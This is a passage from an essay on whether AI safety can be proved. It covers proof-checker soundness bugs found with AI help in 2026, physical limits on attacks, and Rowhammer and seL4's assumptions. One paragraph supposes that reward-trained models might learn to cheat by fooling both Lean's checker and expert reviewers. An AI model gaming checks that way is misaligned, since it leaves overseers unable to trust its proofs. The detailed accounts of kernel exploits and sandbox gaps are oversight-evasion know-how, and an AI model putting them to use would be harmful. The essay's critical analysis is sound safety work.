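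Most people who verify software use richer systems called proof assistants, which help people write proofs as well as check them. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best known. *50 years of proof assistants* traces their basic design to Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and his colleagues built in the 1970s. Users of LCF could write any search program they liked, but only a small kernel could create a theorem, so a bug in a search program might waste time but couldn't produce a false theorem. In Lean and Rocq, the search programs instead write out a complete proof, which the kernel then checks, as Peano Lab explains in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course page. Other people can check the same proof with a kernel of their own. Peano Lab warns that a mistake in the kernel can let through false theorems in either design.

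The kernels of Lean and Rocq are more complicated than Metamath's checker. They have built-in rules for defining new types of object, and they can calculate while they check. Calculation makes proofs much shorter, but it also weakens the claim that checking is easy, because a short proof can require an enormous calculation. In August 2026, Lean's developers limited each number its kernel will handle to 128 megabytes, so that nobody could exhaust a computer's memory with a proof a few lines long.

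### The false proofs of 2026

Tegmark's argument depends on the checker being correct. In 2026, people used AI systems to look for mistakes in the checkers, and found many.

The worst thing a kernel can do is accept a proof of False, the logician's name for a statement that cannot be true, such as 0 = 1. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be led to accept a proof of any statement, including that a dangerous program is safe.

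People working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel, and public records of security flaws describe several Rocq faults from the same year. NVD's *CVE-2026-72705*, an entry in the US government's database, concerns functions that call themselves. A proof assistant has to reject such a function unless the function is sure to finish, because an endless one can "prove" anything. Rocq's test missed calls that a function made through its own arguments, which allowed a proof of False. The developers fixed this in Rocq 9.2.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, which listed no fix, describes another way to prove False, caused by a missing constraint that normally blocks a known paradox.

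Rocq's own audit command, which is supposed to list every assumption that a proof rests on, also failed to reveal either fault. It listed no assumptions for the false proofs. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* describes a separate fault in the command itself. A hostile library can switch off one of Rocq's safety checks and prove False, and the audit will not show that the check was off. Rocq's separate checking program, coqchk, does reject the result.

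On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program was running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. Lean's developers recommend checking proofs from untrusted people with a tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect. Comparator runs the submitted code in a sandbox, extracts only the finished proof as inert data, and compares it with a trusted statement of the theorem.

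Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated mistakes. When somebody defined a new type in terms of an existing one, the official kernel could drop part of the definition without checking it. Nanoda checked that part but failed to verify a name elsewhere. The proof placed an expression that the old version of nanoda would accept in the part that the official kernel dropped.

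Nanoda's developers had fixed their mistake a week before the report about Lean, so the proof fooled only people with an old copy. Kiran Gopinathan reported the official kernel's bug on 28 July, and de Moura's team posted a fix one hour later. According to Lean's release notes for that day, the bug could defeat comparator. Kumar thought the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

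The next release, on 10 August, lists further soundness fixes. Lean's notes sort the bugs by whether they affected comparator users, and say that adding an external checker such as nanoda would have protected those users.

On 21 August, Lean fixed three more routes to False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models.

The first bug was in the kernel's record of which expressions it had found equal. The kernel's equality test can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. The record supplied the missing equality, so whether the kernel treated A and C as equal depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. A carefully constructed input used this inconsistency to create a faulty rule of reasoning. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a page on a site that runs the same tests on many kernels, shows that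 versions back to at least 4.28.0 accepted the bad input. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from the bug, and nanoda rejected both.

Nanoda did accept the false proof that the next bug allowed. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so it must not let anyone extract data that distinguishes them. The kernel's test for whether something was a proof could get stuck, and it then returned "no" instead of rejecting the input. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, another independent kernel, does not have this bug.

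The third was an error in memory management, not logic. Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs, counts how many parts of a program are using each object so that it can free the object's memory when the count reaches zero. It stored this count as a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the count past its maximum, corrupt the memory, and use the damage to make the official kernel accept a proof of False. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were not affected.

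The same release also stopped using old versions of a widely used arithmetic library because their bugs could make Lean give wrong results. A mistake in the library, the runtime or the compiler can have this effect, though people who talk about a small trusted kernel often leave these parts out.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows Lean apparently accepting a proof, only a few lines long, of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The error came from a mismatch outside the kernel, between two versions of an operation that extracts part of a text. The mathematical definition and the fast compiled version gave different answers for extremely large positions. The trick worked only because the proof relied on the compiler being correct. Lean's audit command lists that as an extra assumption, so a careful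 reader would have noticed it.

According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, published in September, all three August bugs needed a deliberately constructed input. They therefore matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to mathematicians who check their own. Supporters of provably safe AI are in the first group, because they expect an untrusted machine, possibly cleverer than they are, to write the proof.

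### How to trust a checker

Kang and Kim observe that "this kernel accepts only genuine proofs" is itself a Π₁ statement about a program. Accepting one false proof would refute it, but no number of correct verdicts can establish it. A kernel that has checked millions of proofs without a known error may still have a flaw, as may a sandbox that nobody has yet escaped from.

Making the kernel smaller helps because people can read it. Most of the mistakes in Lean's kernel concerned its rules for defining types or its shortcuts for speed, and Metamath's checker has neither. But Metamath's simplicity makes proofs longer, and because it treats definitions as axioms, a separate program has to confirm that a new definition doesn't introduce a contradiction. Its 350-line Python checker also depends on a Python interpreter with hundreds of thousands of lines. One compromise is to keep the rich language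 but translate its most complicated parts into a simpler one before the final check. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, is trying this with a tool that rejected both of the exploits an OpenAI agent built in August.

Using several kernels also helps. Lean's slides from June 2026 list four, in three programming languages, and include an open invitation to submit more, on the grounds that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. That summer, nanoda caught some bad proofs that the official kernel accepted, and the Collatz proof needed a separate mistake in each kernel to pass both. But the bad proof of 28 July needed no second mistake to pass lean4lean, because lean4lean's author had copied that part of its design from the official kernel. Even kernels that share no design may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. An extra kernel is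 still worth having against an intelligent attacker, who then has to find one more bug, but it doesn't make an attack impossible.

The most ambitious reply is to prove the checker correct. Mario Carneiro and others are working on this for lean4lean, and have already found one soundness bug in the process. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a checker for a simpler logic that comes with a proof of correctness. His new company uses Candle, so he had a commercial reason to make Lean look bad. But another program has to check the proof about the checker, and that program might have bugs too. The approach is also limited in principle, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker never accepts a contradiction therefore has to assume something stronger than the checker's own logic.

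The regress is less damaging than it looks because formal proofs let engineers defend a few shared claims about one checker and one set of axioms, instead of a new Π₁ claim for every program they deploy. Thousands of people can examine those shared claims for years. Kang and Kim list the soundness of the checker and the consistency of the axioms among four conditions for a proof to establish anything about a deployed system.

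### Whether a checked proof still has to persuade someone

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it, and used the result in their own work, where a mistake would probably come to light. Their belief doesn't come from a derivation from axioms, which hardly anyone writes out. The three thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to give them this attention. They pictured a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", and they thought he would have little reason to believe it.

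The paper infuriated its opponents. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program verification, had called an earlier version a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Leslie Lamport, who brought the term "safety property" into computer science, wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election could not decide which.

Lamport was right about what makes a derivation valid, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were describing why people believe that a derivation is valid. A machine checker changes those reasons without eliminating them. Nobody needs to read the 20,000 lines any more. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, which no group of colleagues will ever read and explain to one another. But people do read the kernel, argue about it, write rival versions and attack it. The social process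 that De Millo and his co-authors thought essential has moved from individual proofs to the program that checks them, and in 2026 it found bugs that had survived many releases.

Lamport has since moved toward a more moderate position. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, which he wrote with Bayer, Benzmüller and others, describes a striking difference between how proof is defined and how mathematicians use proofs in practice, and suggests that proof assistants could help reconcile the two.

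People also have to decide what a checked proof establishes, and the VIPER dispute began over that question. British government scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for uses where a failure could kill people. They described it at several levels of detail, from a specification of what each instruction should do, through a plan of the chip's main components, down to the logic gates. A full proof would have shown that each level correctly implemented the one above.

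Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a proof assistant called HOL to prove part of the chain near the top. The designers relied on less formal reasoning and extensive simulation for much of the rest. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt reviewed the work for NASA in 1990 and concluded that VIPER had been simulated and checked very thoroughly but not formally verified. Promotional material had nonetheless presented the design as proven correct.

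Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought a licence to sell products based on VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court in 1991. It claimed that the ministry had misrepresented what the proof had achieved, which the ministry disputed. In 1987, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted that a court would eventually have to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. According to MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), Charter went into liquidation before a judge could hear the case, so the court never ruled.

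Martyn Thomas, who ran a British software company, objected to reserving the word "proof" for complete formal derivations, because most of mathematics would then be unproven. His objection is fair to mathematicians, but a customer who hears that a chip is mathematically proven may think that design errors have been ruled out, and nobody had ruled them out for VIPER. Cohn had clearly stated the limits of her work in print. The dispute arose because people claimed more than she had proved, which no proof checker can detect. It had nothing to do with a bug in HOL.

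Experts disagree about whether they would notice a false proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026) announces a $256 bet between two of them, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from two or more experienced Lean programmers. He argues that AI companies now reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained on rewards have a long record of cheating. Models might therefore learn to fool both the checker and the people watching it.

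Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for a living, also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks people will catch them. Comparator limits an attacker to supplying a file of inert data, which experts can examine with as many tools as they like. He thinks a trick that fools the kernel will usually look odd in some other tool, as the Collatz proof did. Lean's ordinary front end, which turns source code into something the kernel can check, rejects that proof's bad definition when someone writes it out in the normal way.

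Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a more modest lesson from Lean's troubles. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he refused to gloat because Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own and might have another tomorrow.

Both bettors are thinking of a result important enough for experts to discuss. The Collatz proof attracted attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem, and people were suspicious from the start. A false proof that a program never leaks a password would seem to confirm what everyone involved expected and hoped, so perhaps no one would examine it once the checker had accepted it.

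## Physical impossibility

A theorem that a program never leaks a password does not cover a thief who opens the computer and reads the password off the memory chip. Tegmark wanted the laws of physics to rule out that kind of harm too, but much of what engineers call impossible is only very hard.

### Three kinds of "cannot"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences in which "cannot" has different meanings. Nobody can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane.

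A married bachelor is logically impossible because the description contradicts itself. Mathematical proofs about software establish the same kind of impossibility. If a program behaves exactly as its model does, a leak would be a contradiction.

Physical impossibility depends on the laws of nature. The philosophers Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner give the standard definitions, in which a statement is physically possible if it is consistent with those laws, and physically necessary if it follows from them. Philosophers also call physical impossibility nomological, from the Greek word for law.

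The one-hour flight is merely infeasible, meaning the laws of physics allow it but nobody has the means to make it. A spacecraft in low orbit already covers that distance in about twelve minutes, so the obstacle is that no airline sells such a trip.

People easily mistake infeasibility for impossibility. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes Yudkowsky's admission that whenever he had called something impossible, he had meant "I can't see any way to do that." Such a claim partly reflects the limits of the speaker's knowledge, so it gives little protection against an adversary who may see a way that the speaker missed. Tegmark and Omohundro have this kind of adversary in mind.

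### What a law adds to a clean record

As far as anyone knows, the universe contains no mile-wide sphere of gold or uranium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* uses these examples to introduce the question of how a law differs from an accident. Somebody with enough gold could make the gold sphere, so its absence is an accident. The absence of the uranium sphere is arguably a law, because that much uranium would far exceed its critical mass, the amount needed for a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and would explode before anyone finished building the sphere.

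A safeguard that has passed every test is like the gold sphere, because someone with the means and a motive could still get past it.

The uranium example only works for some uranium, so anyone applying the law has to know which isotopes the metal contains. A bare sphere of uranium-235 becomes critical at about 50 kilograms, but uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of the natural metal, cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself in any amount. Someone with enough money could build the mile-wide sphere from uranium-238.

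Philosophers disagree about what makes something a law of nature. David Lewis thought that the laws are the generalizations in whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity with strength. David Armstrong thought that a law is a real connection between properties, so that being uranium necessitates being less than a mile wide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* describes a broader dispute between necessitarians, who believe in physical necessity, and regularists, who deny it and think that laws only describe what always happens.

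An engineer can mostly ignore this dispute. If it is a law that a certain event never happens, it never happens, whether or not some further necessity underlies the pattern. But Lewis's account helps explain why a law deserves more trust than a test record. On his view, the claim about uranium spheres follows from quantum theory together with facts about uranium, so every experiment that supports quantum theory also supports the claim, even though nobody has tried to build the sphere. No such theory supports the claim that a monitoring system will keep resisting attacks because two hundred have failed.

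### How far one law reaches

Suppose a company encrypts a file with a 256-bit key, and an attacker tries all the possible keys. There are 2^256 of them, or about 1.2 × 10^77, compared with 7,776 for the five-pin lock.

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit. Erasure takes a memory cell that could be in either of two states and puts it in a fixed one. This lowers the cell's entropy, or disorder, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must gain at least as much entropy. They normally gain it as heat, and the minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

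An ordinary computer that counts through the keys has to overwrite at least one bit for each. Even if testing a key cost nothing, the counting alone would use at least 2^256 × 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, or about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the attacker would need its entire output for 3 × 10^22 years. Running the computer at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, would cut the bill by a factor of a hundred, which hardly helps. (A single erasure can beat the limit by luck, because heat fluctuates, but over 10^77 erasures the luck averages out.)

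Landauer's limit does not rule out a search through all 128-bit keys. Counting through them would take at least 10^18 joules, which is less than 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. The search is still infeasible with machines like the computers of 2012, which used about a billion times the minimum energy for each operation. At that rate, it would use more energy than humanity does in a million years.

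Strictly speaking, the limit does not exclude the 256-bit search either. The search would require converting nearly two billion Suns entirely into energy, and our galaxy contains more matter than that. It is impossible only if we also assume that the attacker cannot obtain that much energy, which is a very safe assumption about the attacker's resources but not a law of nature.

The calculation also covers only one method. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any computation reversibly, without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to reconstruct its inputs. Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy use for such a machine, though nobody has built one that could search for keys on this scale. A large quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm would need only about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key. Somebody might also discover a mathematical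 weakness in the cipher. No one has proved that the ciphers in common use lack such weaknesses, and people trust them because decades of attempts to break them have failed, which is a weak proof.

The attacker could also steal the key. Reading it off a note on somebody's desk takes almost no energy. The company wanted to know that no outsider would read the file, but Landauer's limit shows only that one way of reading it would take an infeasible amount of energy.

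A guarantee based on physical limits even depends on which quantity it measures. Experimenters have measured the heat from erasing a single bit, and in 2016 a team flipped a magnetic bit using only 44% more energy than the minimum. But Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed in 2011 that erasing a memory could in theory use angular momentum, the quantity of spin, instead of energy. This would not violate the second law, because the entropy of the surroundings would still have to rise, but it would undermine a guarantee based only on energy use.

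### A reactor that limits itself

In the summer of 1956, the physicist Edward Teller challenged a group at General Atomic, a company in San Diego, to design a nuclear reactor that would be safe even in foolish hands. Freeman Dyson, who was in the group, later recalled that Teller's design had to pass a test. If somebody pulled out all the control rods at once, the reactor should settle at a steady power without melting its fuel.

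Control rods hold back the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. A reactor that depends on them for safety also depends on the people and machinery that move them. The group's design, called TRIGA, relies on the fuel instead.

Slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235, so most reactors contain a material that slows neutrons down, usually the hydrogen in water. When the fuel in such a reactor suddenly gets hotter, the heat takes time to reach the water. TRIGA's designers put much of the hydrogen inside the fuel itself, in a mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride. If somebody pulls out a control rod, the following happens:

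1. The number of fissions climbs steeply, and the fuel heats up at once.
2. The hydrogen atoms in the hot fuel vibrate more energetically, and neutrons that hit them tend to gain speed instead of losing it.
3. The faster neutrons split fewer uranium nuclei and more of them escape from the fuel, so the power falls.

Engineers call this a prompt negative temperature coefficient. It is prompt because no heat has to flow anywhere first, and negative because hotter fuel is less reactive. In a TRIGA, each degree Celsius of warming reduces reactivity, the fractional surplus of neutrons from one generation to the next, by about 0.01 percentage points. If pulling out a rod adds 2%, about 200 degrees of warming cancels it, although in a sudden burst the fuel briefly gets hotter than that. Operators produce such bursts on purpose. A reactor that normally runs at a megawatt or less can exceed 1,000 megawatts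 for about a hundredth of a second and then drop back with no one touching the controls.

Omohundro wants safeguards that argument and bribery cannot defeat, and the hydrogen in the reactor's fuel provides one. But it only ends the runaway reaction, so the operators still need the rods to switch the reactor off. The safeguard also depends on the reactor containing the right amount of the right fuel. If somebody loaded a core with 12% of excess reactivity, the fuel would have to warm by 1,200 degrees to cancel it, and hydrogen escaping from fuel that hot could burst the metal casing, even though the temperature coefficient would be just as negative as before. People therefore have to keep the excess small, and others have to check that they did.

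The coefficient also protects against only the kind of accident that Teller asked the designers to prevent. It cannot stop somebody from stealing the fuel or draining the pool of water that shields the staff from radiation.

### Security guaranteed by quantum mechanics

TRIGA's designers did not have to worry about anyone heating the hydrogen from outside to manipulate the reactor. But quantum key distribution, a way for two people to agree on a secret key, has to withstand an intelligent attacker. For years its supporters said that physics guaranteed its security.

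Bennett, who had also worked on reversible computing, proposed the first version with Gilles Brassard in 1984. The sender encodes each bit in the polarization of a single photon, choosing at random between two settings. The receiver measures each photon, also choosing a setting at random. They then compare settings in public and keep only the bits where their settings matched.

Quantum mechanics prevents an eavesdropper from perfectly copying a photon in an unknown state, so she has to measure it and send on a replacement. She will pick the wrong measurement setting half the time, and when she does, her replacement will give the receiver the wrong bit half the time. If she intercepts every photon, a quarter of the bits will be wrong. The sender and receiver compare a sample of their bits and throw the key away if they find too many errors.

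In 2010, Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and their colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could learn the whole key without causing extra errors. They demonstrated the weakness in commercial equipment from ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. They shone bright light into the receiver's detectors, which stopped responding to single photons and reacted only to pulses above a certain brightness.

The eavesdropper could then measure each photon and send the receiver a bright pulse encoding her result. If the receiver chose the same setting she had, the whole pulse reached one detector and triggered it. If he chose the other setting, the pulse split between two detectors and was too weak to trigger either. The receiver therefore recorded only bits that she already knew, and the comparison looked normal.

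Lydersen and his colleagues broke no law of physics. The security proof applied to detectors that respond to single photons, and the bright light made the real detectors behave differently, much as Rowhammer makes memory cells behave in ways the textbook description leaves out. ID Quantique worked on countermeasures, but a patch for one attack does not show that the revised detector fits the model in every other respect.

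Device-independent schemes go further and treat the equipment as a pair of sealed boxes whose contents the users don't need to know. The two users test the boxes with a game. In each round, each box receives a random question, 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1 without communicating with the other. The boxes win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when the answers must differ. If the answers were fixed in advance, the boxes could win at most 75% of the time, because no set of fixed answers satisfies all four combinations of questions. Boxes that share entangled particles, whose measurements are linked in a way that only quantum mechanics allows, can win about 85% of the time.

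A score reliably above 75% therefore shows that no complete list of answers existed for an eavesdropper to copy. The users can calculate from the score the most she could know, then discard enough of the raw key to make her knowledge negligible. Blinded detectors that only repeated what she had sent would fail the test.

In 2022, a group at Oxford produced a key in this way from ions about two metres apart, in roughly eight hours. By early 2026, a Chinese team had reported collecting enough data, over about 26 days, for a secure key between single atoms joined by 11 kilometres of optical fibre. It also reported entanglement good enough for a key over 100 kilometres, but only assuming an endlessly long run. These experiments are far too slow to replace the commercial systems, which still depend on assumptions about how some of their parts behave.

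Even the device-independent schemes rely on some assumptions. The questions have to be random, the users have to know that they are talking to each other and not to an impostor, and somebody has to check that the boxes don't contain a hidden radio that sends the key to the eavesdropper.

### What if physicists have the laws wrong?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks physics is a poor foundation for a permanent guarantee. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued against people who thought that building advanced AI without a proof of safety would probably end the human race. Our best understanding of the laws of physics, he wrote, "seems to radically change from time to time", so a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant at the next revision. Yampolskiy quotes the passage to support his own view that even if somebody built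 a safe AI, nobody could prove it was safe.

Physicists have replaced fundamental theories, as Goertzel says, but a new theory has to account for the measurements that the old one got right. Revisions have therefore usually left established limits almost intact within the range where people had tested them. Einstein replaced Newton's mechanics, yet for a car at 100 kilometres an hour, the two theories give kinetic energies that differ by less than one part in 10^14. A guarantee with a safety margin can tolerate errors that small, even if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Ronald Giere's view, the generalizations we call laws are often not true.

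Revisions can also make the limits stricter. Newton's mechanics set no maximum speed for a signal, and Einstein's does.

A worse danger is that the law is right but somebody has overlooked a way around it. In 1862, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not lit the Earth for as long as 500 million years, because no energy source he considered could have kept it burning. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Thomson relied on the conservation of energy, which still holds, but nobody then knew about nuclear fusion. He did allow for a source he didn't know about. A superintelligent attacker would be more likely than anyone else to find a physical process that a proof had overlooked.

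The reply to Goertzel is therefore strongest for machines that work under familiar conditions, such as a chip at room temperature, and for claims that depend on a general law instead of a list of known mechanisms. It is weaker for untested conditions, and because it relies on the history of science, it can't be a mathematical proof. Goertzel suggested that "provably" safe might mean that safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that "some responsible party" finds reasonable. That party has the same role as Tegmark's judge, who would have much better evidence for the second law of thermodynamics than for a company's test results.

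### What a physical guarantee has to state

Anyone who says that physics guarantees a machine's safety should be able to name the law, state which quantity it limits and by how much, and list the facts about the machine's construction that show the law applies to it. Without those facts, the limit may not hold for that machine.

A gadget powered by one AA battery cannot boil a litre of water. The law behind this claim is the conservation of energy, and the quantity is the energy available. An AA battery holds about 10,000 joules, while heating a litre of water from room temperature to boiling takes more than 300,000. The construction facts are that the gadget contains one such battery and nothing else that could release energy, such as fuel. An inspector could check all of this in a few minutes, and nobody, however intelligent, could get the missing energy out of the battery.

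But the gadget could use a tiny fraction of a joule to switch on an electric kettle. Conservation of energy limits how much the gadget can heat the water with its own battery, but not which other energy sources it can turn on. To guarantee that the water stays cold, somebody also has to make sure no kettle is within reach.

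## What connects a proof to a real machine

The kettle is outside the calculation about the battery, and every proof about a machine leaves something out in the same way. An argument that a device is safe because of a proof therefore needs three premises:

1. **Proof:** the mathematical model of the device meets the specification.
2. **Model adequacy:** the real device can do nothing relevant to safety that the model cannot do.
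3. **Specification adequacy:** a device that meets the specification is safe in the sense people care about.

If all three are true, the device is safe. To see why, suppose it did harm. Specification adequacy implies that the device violated its specification, and model adequacy implies that the model could violate it too, which the proof rules out.

Only the proof is purely mathematical. Model adequacy concerns how well a mathematical object matches a physical one, so engineers have to support it with measurements, inspections and physical laws, such as those that limit the TRIGA reactor. Specification adequacy depends on what people want from the device, so people have to judge it.

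The AI pioneer John McCarthy (1989) illustrated how the premises differ in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, where he imagined a program that does part of a control tower's job. The program is supposed to clear a plane to land only after the previous plane has landed and left the runway. Whether it always follows this rule is a mathematical question that can be settled from the text of the program and the properties of the programming language. But the goal is for planes to land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft, and the absence of planes that aren't using the system.

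McCarthy thought that a proof could also cover safe landings, given a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. Pilots who disobey instructions would then be a reason to doubt that theory, whereas in a proof about the program alone they are a reason to doubt that the specification captures safety.

### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the idea of proving programs correct rested on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. Deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, which people can know about only through experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

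In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart, Leveson and six colleagues called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous, and replied that their field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about what happens on hardware. Fetzer answered that "absolute" verification is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, and that the "relative" verification that can apply to them is not conclusive. He also suggested that the ten ride on cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, to show that they could verify the new programs on the way.

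Fetzer mainly criticized Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had written in 1969 that people could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by pure deduction. The logician Jon Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) but left out the phrase "in any given environment". When a reader, Richard Dudley of MIT, complained about the omission, Barwise replied that the phrase was ambiguous. He said Fetzer's argument refuted Hoare if Hoare meant the computer's actual surroundings, but not if he meant a mathematical description of them.

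Barwise thought both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it represents, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. In his view, program verification is applied mathematics, like predicting an orbit. Nobody can prove that the model fits, but people can have good reason to believe it does, especially for a machine they built themselves. He expected much more trouble from a computer's users and surroundings. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

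Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims verification makes testing unnecessary. McCarthy came close to claiming this when he wrote that the goal was "to eliminate testing the program on cases". But he also listed what could go wrong after a successful proof, including a broken machine, a manual that misdescribes it, and a specification that isn't what the customer wanted.

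Fetzer was right that no proof can show that a model is adequate, but as his critics pointed out, engineers can have strong evidence that it is. Tegmark and Omohundro can't use the ten researchers' defense, however, because they do want a guarantee about physical machines.

### Kang and Kim's four conditions

Kang and Kim divide the argument slightly differently. Once a checker has accepted a proof of safety, they say, the deployed system is certain to be safe only if four conditions hold:

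1. The checker is sound. Otherwise it may have accepted something that isn't a proof.
2. The axioms are consistent. Otherwise they may prove a false statement.
3. The mathematical definitions are adequate. Otherwise the theorem may be true without meaning that the system is safe.
4. The schema, which assigns each symbol in the model to something in the world, is adequate. Otherwise the model may be safe while the deployed system is not.

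A sound checker and consistent axioms make the proof itself trustworthy. Specification adequacy means that the definitions are adequate, and model adequacy means that the schema is adequate.

The axioms need only be consistent because, as Kang and Kim explain, consistent axioms can't prove a false safety property, though they can prove some other false statements. Suppose the axioms proved "this program never does harm" and the statement were false. Some input would then make the program do harm after a finite number of steps. Ordinary axioms of arithmetic can prove the result of any finite computation, so the axioms would also prove that the program does harm, which would make them inconsistent.

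Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a proof about a sandbox needs a schema to connect it to a deployed system. The schema has to state which of the real system's channels count as inputs and which events count as an escape. If somebody leaves out a channel, no mathematical derivation will reveal the omission. Kang and Kim see the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a failure of this kind, because OpenAI assumed in its tests that the sandbox could not do something that the deployed version could.

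### How Rowhammer defeats a correct proof

Rowhammer, the attack that both Omohundro and his critics cite, shows how model adequacy can fail while the proof stays valid.

The main memory in most computers stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip recharges every row, typically about every 64 milliseconds. To read or write one bit, the chip has to switch on its whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. One disturbance does no damage, but switching a row on and off takes only about 50 nanoseconds, so a program can do it more than a million times between two recharges. In many chips, that changes the charge on a capacitor in a neighbouring row enough to flip its bit.

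Suppose somebody has proved that no program can change another program's memory. The proof uses a model in which writing to a cell changes only that cell and reading changes nothing. An attacking program that uses only cells it has permission to use can still change a protected cell in the real chip, even though every step of the attack is legal in the model and leaves that cell unchanged there.

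Omohundro explains that engineers work with a stack of models, each relying on the one below. A chip's digital circuits rest on its physical layout, which rests on electrodynamics and the behaviour of materials. Design rules normally keep these layers separate, but Rowhammer lets an attacker reach below the digital layer. The problem has worsened as memory chips have become denser, and he thinks the attackers are winning against the fixes that people have designed.

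He would prefer chips that provably behave as the digital model requires. For the vulnerable chips already in use, he wants a formal electrodynamic model from which someone could work out every access pattern that flips a bit. AI systems would then rewrite software so that it provably never produces those patterns. Somebody would still have to show that the electrodynamic model fits every chip that runs the software, including badly made ones that leak faster than the rest.

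### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system core, have published a list of the places where faults could remain. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following assumptions:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions, and has not suffered tampering.
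- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel properly and put it in the right starting state.
- Any device that can write to memory without going through the processor either behaves itself or is absent.
- The model includes every channel through which secret information could leak.

The developers know that the assumption about leaks is false. Their model leaves out timing, so a program might learn something about another program's secrets from how long its own operations take. The proof that secrets don't leak holds only for the channels in the model. Sison (2026) describes work to extend the seL4 proofs to cover protection against timing leaks. An earlier study found that several processors had no instruction for clearing some of their internal state, so certain leaks could not be closed.

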